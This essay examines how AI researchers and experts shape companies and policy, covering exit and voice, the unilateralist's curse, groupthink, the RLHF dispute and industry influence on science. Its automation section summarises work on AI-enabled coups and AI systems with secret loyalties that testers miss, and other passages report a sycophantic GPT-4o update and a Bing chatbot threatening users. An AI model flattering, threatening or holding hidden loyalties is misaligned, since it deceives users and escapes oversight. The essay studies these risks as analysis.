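Anonymity protected the employees from dismissal, but it also limited what the warnings could achieve, because outsiders could not judge how many researchers held each view or how senior they were. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A hearing where named researchers could testify with legal protection would give Congress better evidence than a press report can.

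### Whether to leave or stay

Hirschman was suspicious of people who stay to do good from within. He drew on former White House official James Thomson's account of how President Lyndon Johnson's administration treated officials who doubted the Vietnam War. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, regularly argued against escalation. This let his colleagues feel they had heard the other side and let Ball feel he had done his duty, while the war kept growing. Hirschman noticed that such officials can always find a reason to postpone resigning, because the worse the policy becomes, the more dangerous it seems to leave it to others.

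A safety researcher at an AI company can fall into the same trap. But researchers who leave lose information and access. While Balesni was at OpenAI, he could give a proposal to the chief scientist and discuss it with a board member. After his dismissal, he could only write to them. Researchers outside the company may not know which proposals need an answer.

Leaving makes the most sense for someone who could be replaced by a person just as capable and just as worried about safety. The company's work would hardly change, and the person who left could speak more freely. Someone whose successor would care less about safety gives up much more by leaving. For a researcher who improves the models' capabilities, the work itself may add to the danger. If that researcher is hard to replace, leaving could help by slowing the company down, unless a competitor benefits instead.

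Resigning quietly has the fewest advantages, because the company loses a critic and the public learns nothing. It also changes who remains. In the invented company with 200 researchers, suppose that the 20 who care most about a dangerous project resign after the company refuses to stop it. Losing them hurts the company badly, but the next time such a project comes up, it may find that none of the remaining 180 is willing to leave over it. The Nigerian railways lost their most demanding customers to lorries in the same way.

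Coxon's resignation avoided some of this loss because it led other people to speak. His exit attracted attention and his colleagues' public support made it credible, and neither would have been as effective alone. This is only one case, and it depended on Anthropic tolerating employees who publicly agreed with him. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a researcher there had more reason to expect to be fired for speaking to outsiders.

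For most researchers, then, staying is more useful than leaving as long as managers still respond to objections and the researcher can name a decision that would make them quit. Deciding this in advance, preferably with colleagues, makes it harder to keep putting off leaving. It also makes the threat to leave more credible, since the company knows what it has to do to keep them.

### If AI systems can do the researchers' work

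Researchers can bargain because companies need them and cannot easily find more, but the companies are trying to automate their jobs. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. Automation would move a company from the top row of the table above to the bottom one. If the cost of replacing a researcher falls from $10 million to $1 million, the share of researchers who must be ready to leave rises from 7.5% to 75%.

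In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to governments. People who try to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, military and security units did not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson and his colleagues argue that a leader with sufficiently capable AI systems might no longer need so many soldiers, officials or researchers. They are particularly worried about systems built to obey one person, systems with secret loyalties that testers miss, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

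An AI company could lose its internal opposition even if nobody planned a coup. If 20 people and a large number of AI systems can do the work of 200 researchers, managers can choose the 20 they trust most. The company would no longer have to listen to employees who objected, and those it had let go would no longer know what it was building.

Partial automation could increase researchers' leverage for a while. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research but people still had to do the rest, each person who left would hold up far more work. Twenty indispensable researchers might have more leverage than 200 do now. This would last only until AI systems could do the remaining work, and the company would have a strong incentive to automate it quickly.

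Automation also threatens the influence employees have by leaving more than the influence they have by speaking out. As long as a company employs someone with access and the law protects that person, they can report something dangerous, however easy they are to replace. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose further checks that do not depend on scarce staff, including training AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, searching them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Companies have little reason to accept such limits from people they no longer need, so researchers who want them would do better to press for them while losing a researcher still costs a company millions.

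## Mistakes small expert groups are prone to

Researchers who are hard to replace can make a company change course, possibly for the worse. Small expert groups are prone to some mistakes even when their members are clever and well-meaning. One member can act on an error that nobody else shares. A whole group can learn the same error from the same teachers, give up on a good idea too early, or keep quiet about its doubts.

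### When one person is enough to act

Suppose five virologists each know how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, and four of them see this. The fifth believes the benefit to vaccine research justifies the risk and publishes, so the others' restraint doesn't prevent the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

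In their model, an act has an unknown true value, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, but each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person will wrongly act only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With twenty people, at least one acts 97% of the time.

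The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any member can block an act, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If the act is worth +1 and all five people must agree, it goes ahead only 42% of the time. The table compares four rules for five people who judge independently.

| Rule | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Good act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
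| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote is the best rule here unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Before a shuttle launch, for example, it makes sense to give several people a veto and accept many needless delays, because losing the crew is far worse than a delay.

People who cannot hold a vote, perhaps because the subject is secret, can instead require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. If good and bad acts are equally common and most have values near zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people able to act should do so only when her estimate is above 1. An act worth −1 then goes ahead 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each person acts on any positive estimate, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. They also note that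 letting the tallest person decide would help, since height is unrelated to optimism.

The historical evidence for this advice is mixed. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, as many others could have done, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But Daniel Ellsberg also acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have made history go better, but they argue that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have corrected for this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them.

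Their answer is reasonable, but it means that the right amount of conformity depends on what else discourages people from acting. A scientist with a dangerous result can advance her career by publishing it, so she should be more cautious than her own estimate suggests. An employee who wants to report a danger may lose his job, and telling him to defer to his colleagues as well could leave nobody willing to speak. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because someone who already allows for being the most optimistic person in the group doesn't need to make the correction twice.

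### Ten experts who are worth fewer than two

The majority vote does so well in the table because the five people make independent errors. But experts who had the same teachers and use the same data tend to be wrong in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of sources whose errors are correlated in this way is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

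Averaging experts' judgments improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair among *n* equally good experts has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are as accurate as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are as accurate as just under 2, and adding more would never raise the figure above 2.

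Suppose each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If ten experts' errors were independent, their average would be off by about 3 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by 7.4 points, and consulting another ninety experts with similarly correlated errors would reduce that only to 7.1. Adding one equally accurate expert with independent errors would help far more, because the group would go from being equivalent to 1.8 independent experts to 2.8. But the leader would have to give the newcomer about a third of the total weight, which the other ten are likely to resent.

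When shared training makes experts' judgments correlated, the unilateralist's curse becomes milder, but majority voting, its best remedy, becomes less reliable. In a group of five with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one person would act alone falls from 58% to about 41%, because people who think alike are less likely to include one unusual optimist. The chance that a majority approves the harmful act rises from 3% to about 11%.

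*Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that agreement between experts varies greatly from one subject to another, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Experts in a field also find it hard to tell how much of their agreement comes from shared habits. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that scientists trust results from colleagues whose methods they understand, and so feel more certain when the results are less independent. A laboratory that repeats a study with the same data and software may only repeat the study's mistakes. A result that survives different data and a different method is better evidence, but scientists in the field may find it harder to judge.

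### Agreeing too soon

Experts who begin with different views can lose the benefit of those differences by sharing everything they learn. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers considering a new treatment, which is in fact better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

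Suppose two of four researchers test a treatment that is better than the alternative, and both get discouraging results. Each had a 40% chance of such a result, so the chance that both would get one is 16%. If all four researchers see both results, even the most hopeful one lowers her estimate of the chance that the treatment is better from 66% to 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at 56% and tried again.

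Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring, and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The ring groups took longer to agree but were right more often, because a run of results that were misleading by chance did not reach everyone at once.

This result holds only for some settings. Zollman's better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, a difference that is very hard to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulation with six researchers and other success rates. When the better option succeeded 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points, and at 53% it had disappeared. Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's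 original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact is poor advice for real scientists because they cannot know beforehand how much two theories will differ. More researchers or more data would work better, and so would having some people keep testing the option they think is worse. Too much disagreement can also be a problem. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that either limited information or stubborn researchers could keep a group considering rival ideas, but a group with both might never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn of the harm done when scientists are slow to accept a successful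 theory.

Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups of people tried to solve a problem. Those who always saw each other's answers explored too little, although everyone benefited when someone found a good answer. The best compromise seemed to be seeing the answers every third round. A research funder could get much the same benefit by letting results circulate freely while paying a few people to keep working on an unpopular idea, as CIFAR did for neural networks after the perceptrons dispute.

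### Groupthink

In these simulations researchers always report what they find, but real advisers sometimes hide their doubts. In 1961 President Kennedy approved an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs by about 1,400 exiles, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's aides, had opposed the plan in writing but said little in the decisive meetings. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis drew on this and similar failures to argue that members of a close-knit group under stress come to value agreement so much that they stop examining their plan, especially if the group has a forceful leader and little contact with outsiders.

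Experiments support some of Janis's theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave teams of students a problem to solve. Teams whose leader announced a preferred solution at the start proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts than teams whose leader invited discussion. Whether the members already knew each other made no clear difference, although Janis considered close ties central. A 1994 review by Brian Mullen and colleagues may explain why. It found that groups tended to make worse decisions when their members liked each other, but better ones when their members were committed to the task.

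Janis's historical cases are weaker evidence, since he chose them knowing how they had turned out. The Bay of Pigs invasion also has other explanations. Kennedy had inherited the plan, and cancelling it would have exposed him to accusations of being soft on communism.

The best-supported remedy only requires the leader to keep her opinion to herself until the others have spoken. Appointing someone to argue the other side, which Janis also recommended, seems less effective. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought of more new ideas when they faced a sincere dissenter than when someone was playing devil's advocate.

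### Founding AI companies for safety reasons

People who feared advanced AI helped start several of the companies that now build it. Some of DeepMind's founders were already worried about AI's dangers when they set up the company in 2010. In 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic.

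Supporters of starting a company to build a dangerous technology argue that careful people can influence it only by helping to build it. They say this lets careful people study the most capable models, set an example for competitors and speak to governments with authority. Critics object that each new company gives the others a reason to hurry.

The unilateralist's curse applies only partly to decisions to found AI companies. People who thought that another AI company would do harm did not start one, so the founders were necessarily optimists, and their sincerity is little evidence that they were right. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever does it, while the founders believed that it mattered a great deal who built advanced AI, and they may have been correct. However, if several groups each believe that they are the most careful, all of them will join the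 race. The reasoning also spread among people who knew each other and read the same warnings, so the number of founders who accepted it is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

There is a fairly strong case that OpenAI increased the danger. Google had invented the design behind modern language models and had its own chatbot, but it was slow to release one. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to respond. Someone else would probably have released a similar product before long, so OpenAI may have brought the race forward by only a year or two. A founder who wanted more time to solve safety problems would still consider that a serious loss.

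Anthropic's record is harder to judge. The company held back an early version of Claude in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up competition, and released it after ChatGPT came out. Other companies copied its frontier safety policy, but Anthropic has since become a leading competitor and dropped its pledge to pause. Jacob Coxon criticised the belief among its staff that nobody else would be as careful. That belief would justify staying in the race however dangerous it became, so people who hold it need to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

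### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers may also have sped up AI with a training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

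Christiano hoped that RLHF would be a first step towards controlling much more capable systems, with AI helping people to judge answers they could not judge alone. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers could not study the method's deeper failures until someone had made it work. He also thought its commercial effect was small, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He thought that slowing progress by keeping AI less useful could backfire if companies later caught up in a rush.

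Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment and had brought powerful AI about 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at 1 to 4 weeks, and credited its success mainly to a free, convenient chat window and a better underlying model.

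The evidence on usefulness favours Habryka, though not decisively. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the small model had also learned from example answers written by people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka's other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess, and other readers thought Microsoft might simply have trained it badly.

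Habryka also doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF independently. Anthropic had also developed it, but many of its staff came from OpenAI, so it was hardly a separate case. DeepMind used RLHF in its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the project, had worked on the method at OpenAI. Later adoption by companies such as Meta is weak evidence either way, because they had already seen ChatGPT succeed.

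Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team deserves no credit for its benefits, and if they would not have, his team is responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that doing something earlier still matters. He is right, but earlier work also gives product teams a head start, so his defence depends on safety researchers having made better use of the extra time than product teams did.

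He conceded that the most convincing objection was that most of the planned follow-up research had not worked well on models as capable as GPT-3. He had expected the more ambitious methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and lost little, at least on those methods. By contrast, ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, had about 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

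Later events support some of the critics' technical worries too. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists the objection that the method rewards whatever people approve of, even if it is false. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Christiano had never claimed that RLHF would solve such problems, and a working example made them easier to study. However, much of the progress since late 2024 has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, such as correct proofs and working programs. RLHF may therefore have contributed less to today's most dangerous abilities than it seemed to in 2023.

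RLHF probably did more in its first years to make AI marketable than to prevent the disasters that worried its inventors. Christiano and Habryka both estimated the delay in weeks, so the harm was still modest if either is roughly right. However, Christiano was judging his own work, and Habryka had argued against it for years. Before starting similar work, a safety team could ask someone with no stake in it to estimate how much it would speed up AI, and record what safety result would justify that speedup.

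## Whose interests the experts serve

People who know a technology well but have no stake in it can be hard to find, because the companies that sell it often pay for much of the research. A company can benefit from this without bribing anyone or falsifying data. Even if the experts say exactly what they believe, the company can choose whom to fund and which results to publicise.

### Funding the right methods

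In the 1970s cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, often came before a fatal heart attack, so drugs that steadied the heartbeat seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether they survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more hopeful, judged a drug by whether it suppressed irregular beats. This took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

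The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) recount in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that drug companies preferred partners who used the quicker method. Manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers kept them off the stage. Winkle lost his industry contracts after he noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. Researchers who kept using the quicker method published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and soon researchers without industry funding used it too.

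In 1989 a government-funded trial that counted deaths reported that 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had prescribed such drugs so widely that one estimate puts the resulting deaths in the tens of thousands or more. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before companies funded him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

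A funder can shift a field's conclusions by supporting researchers whose methods already favour its product, which Holman and Bruner call *industrial selection*. Suppose 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and four of them use a method that makes a drug look better than it is. Those four produce 20% of the results. If the drug's manufacturer pays each of them to run another 100 trials, their share rises to 37%. They will probably also train about 37% of the newcomers, who then qualify for the company's money.

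In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a company funded researchers whose methods tended to favour its drug. The more the company spent, the less likely the group was to recognise that the drug was worse than no treatment. The money had no effect if everyone started with the same method, because the company then had no favourable method to select. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the problem worse. For example, if the agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials, a researcher with 60 trials of her own and 20 funded by the company qualifies, but a colleague with 70 of his own does not. The group did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support. Scientists would probably resent that rule, since it disregards real work.

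The simulated researchers accept each other's results without question and never argue about methods, so the model may overestimate how long such an error lasts. Cardiologists did argue about methods, but they still needed a decade and an expensive public trial to settle the matter.

### Choosing which results to share

A company can also mislead policy makers without affecting the research. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed to use other research to dispute such findings. Their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to the industry. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincing evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. He was right, but his work helped the companies suggest that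 something other than smoking was to blame.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner simulated this tactic, which they call *selective sharing*, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). They used the same kind of network model that Kevin Zollman used to study scientific error. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one. Policy makers start out sceptical, run no tests and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only the ones where the new treatment did badly. In many runs, the scientists became nearly certain that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

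The propagandist needs results that are misleading by chance, and small studies produce far more of them than large ones. The table assumes that the old treatment works 50% of the time, the new one works 55% of the time, and scientists have 1,000 patients to test the new one on.

| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study makes the new treatment look worse | Misleading studies to expect |
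|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | About 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

A larger difference between the treatments also makes the propagandist's job harder. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies would be misleading.

Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists. But if they always listened to the same number, adding scientists to the field often made them easier to fool, because the propagandist had more results to choose from. Long scientific disputes could also help the propagandist, so the slow agreement that sometimes protects scientists from a wrong theory can harm the public.

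Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. When a simulated journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

The simulation's main weakness is that its policy makers never suspect that the propagandist is choosing what to show them. A sensible minister would ask what a tobacco company had left out. The simulated policy makers also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist, and the propagandist had less influence when Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting. The simulation shows how selective sharing can fool a trusting listener, but it cannot measure how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation.

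### The physicists who sold doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a few physicists helped delay action on several dangers by making settled science look uncertain. They included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences; William Nierenberg, who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography; Robert Jastrow, who founded a NASA research institute; and Fred Singer, who had worked on weather satellites. The table lists their part in four disputes.

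| Subject | Position or role | Channel | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Seitz directed research funding for a cigarette maker from 1979; Singer disputed the danger of passive smoking | Grants and a think-tank report | Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009 |
| Acid rain | Singer suggested that controls might cost more than they were worth | A White House panel that Nierenberg chaired | Congress required large cuts in pollution in 1990 |
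| Ozone | Singer blamed natural changes in the atmosphere | Articles in the press | Countries agreed limits in 1987 and tightened them in 1990 |
| Climate | Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg blamed the sun for most of the warming | A think-tank report and White House briefings in 1989 | Countries signed a treaty without binding limits in 1992 |

Money does not seem to have been their main motive. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book portrays Seitz as a fierce anti-communist who defended private enterprise and opposed regulation. The others held similar views. The tobacco industry did not have to change Seitz's mind, so his case resembles industrial selection.

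The physicists reached the public mainly through the press. Oreskes and Conway complain that reporters called the effects of smoking "unsettled long after scientists had concluded otherwise" (quoted in Yale Climate Connections, 2010). Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) sampled articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, though most climate scientists by then thought that humans were contributing. The study doesn't show how much of this false balance came from the physicists and how much from reporters' habits.

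Their effect on policy is much harder to establish. The climate researcher Hulme, in *My 2010 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*, quotes the book's claim that politicians used the men's statements as "justification for inaction". But politicians who want a justification may already have decided not to act. The Reagan administration was already reluctant to regulate acid rain when it appointed Nierenberg's panel, and all the members except Singer accepted that the problem was serious, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*. Tobacco companies also had advertising, political donations and millions of addicted customers.

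Ozone is the clearest counterexample. In material on the House Natural Resources Committee's website, Oreskes writes that almost no ozone researchers shared Singer's theory. Governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals despite the doubt he raised. Doubt probably works best when acting would be expensive and powerful people already want to wait.

Critics have challenged the book's treatment of Nierenberg. Oreskes and Conway had argued in a 2008 paper that, for political reasons, he steered a 1983 Academy report on climate away from a growing consensus. In response, *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, by Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, argues that the whole committee agreed on the conclusions and that these matched the science of the time. One of the three is William Nierenberg's son, so they are not neutral, but a peer-reviewed journal published their work, and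 it raises a fair question about how much one chairman could control.

The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, published a more hostile reply objecting that Oreskes never interviewed the men she accused. Interviews might have clarified their motives. But documents from the time are better evidence of what they told governments than their memories decades later, and Nierenberg died in 2000.

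### Two charges about AI policy

Some critics accuse AI companies of bending policy and research to suit themselves. Others accuse donors who fear an AI catastrophe of placing their own people in government. Both accusations may be partly true.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts about how companies influence AI policy. Experts named agenda setting as an important means of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Companies could set the agenda, for instance, by offering their own safety policies as the model for regulation.

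Researchers who study large models often depend on companies for computing power, which gives those companies some say over the research. One interviewee added that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". This kind of industrial selection would affect AI safety research even if every scientist stayed honest.

The interviews are weak evidence of how much companies have changed policy, because the counts show what experts considered important, not which decisions companies changed. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers.

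Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest, and the interviewees suggested 14 different goals for regulation. They mostly feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, although that is the usual meaning of capture in debates about AI.

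The study came from RAND, one of the institutions central to the accusation against donors. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (*Politico*, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come to a senator's office directly from OpenAI.

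Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that the network's support for licensing advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant, its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

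Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. In a 2022 document, however, the funder, Open Philanthropy, invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, while also saying that it valued ideological diversity. The invitation partly undercuts Zwetsloot's reply. Senators' offices answered that fellows worked under supervision and that senators made the decisions. But a senator can make every final decision and still leave much of the real authority to whoever understands the subject, as Aghion and Tirole's model shows.

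Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller firms. They would at first, but a licensing requirement could also stop a small firm from growing into a rival. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. This removes the motive of personal gain, although his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. OpenAI's chief executive supported licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement makes it unlikely that the network was simply working for both companies.

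The network's secrecy is harder to defend. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, told members of another policy network that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the members to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND, which had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research that month, said he did so because the proposal was unfinished, and that funders could not influence its conclusions.

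*Politico*'s report is good evidence that the network had access to lawmakers, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did, since Congress did not pass a licensing law. The companies had far more lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry groups had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The few fellows who worked inside congressional offices could still have disproportionate influence, because they can help draft bills before lobbyists see them.

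### What companies gain by warning of danger

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their most advanced models dangerous. The Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) examines what they had to gain. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a model powerful enough to be dangerous may also look valuable to investors. The warnings could also help the companies appear responsible before the midterm elections and shape the rules they would have to follow.

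Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from military uses of AI that already kill people. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the calls to slow down as fearmongering. In response, Anthropic said it had wanted regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

A company can benefit from a warning that is true, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real. Its requests are more informative. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the minister finds the bomber enthusiast most credible when he recommends few bombers. Similarly, a warning is more convincing when the company gives up something substantial, as OpenAI did when it paused training. It is less convincing when the company proposes rules that would rarely constrain it, which was the main complaint about Anthropic's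 leaked bill. Even this test is imperfect, because the pause could also have reassured investors. Outside evidence helps more. METR and Redwood, for example, examined some of the records of the Hugging Face attack themselves.

### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosing research plans works better than disclosing advisers' interests. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard care may also have made it harder to show that new treatments helped, but registration makes it much harder to hide an unwelcome result or switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. AI companies could also register safety tests before running them.

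Telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. Most experts in the study by Wei and colleagues also doubted that transparency rules would be enough. Congress should still know who pays a fellow, but it also needs someone to check the fellow's work.

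Rival experts can do some of that checking. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argues that the US government relies too heavily on computer scientists. Congress had asked a task force of AI specialists how to give more researchers access to computing power and data. Their 104-page report described in detail how to run such a service, but had only two paragraphs on the economic problem it was meant to solve. He thinks economists might have found that computing costs were seldom a serious barrier to new companies. The task force should have examined that claim, though it is open to dispute and university researchers may face a barrier that companies do not.

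Rival experts are less useful if an interested party chose them, as tobacco companies did with their scientists. They also need to see proposals early. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies might have the most influence before anyone has drafted a law. Publishing proposals at that stage would let critics object while the basic choices are still open. Anthropic promised to revise its bill within two days of the leak, which suggests this can work quickly. Publication is not enough if officials ignore the objections, as they did with the Dual EC encryption standard. Well-funded groups can also flood a consultation with comments.

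Technical staff employed by the government could read those comments and test the claims in them. Even Zwetsloot told *Politico* that he hoped government would eventually have enough permanent experts to make programmes like his unnecessary. These staff could also leave for industry, because companies will pay well for people who helped write the rules.

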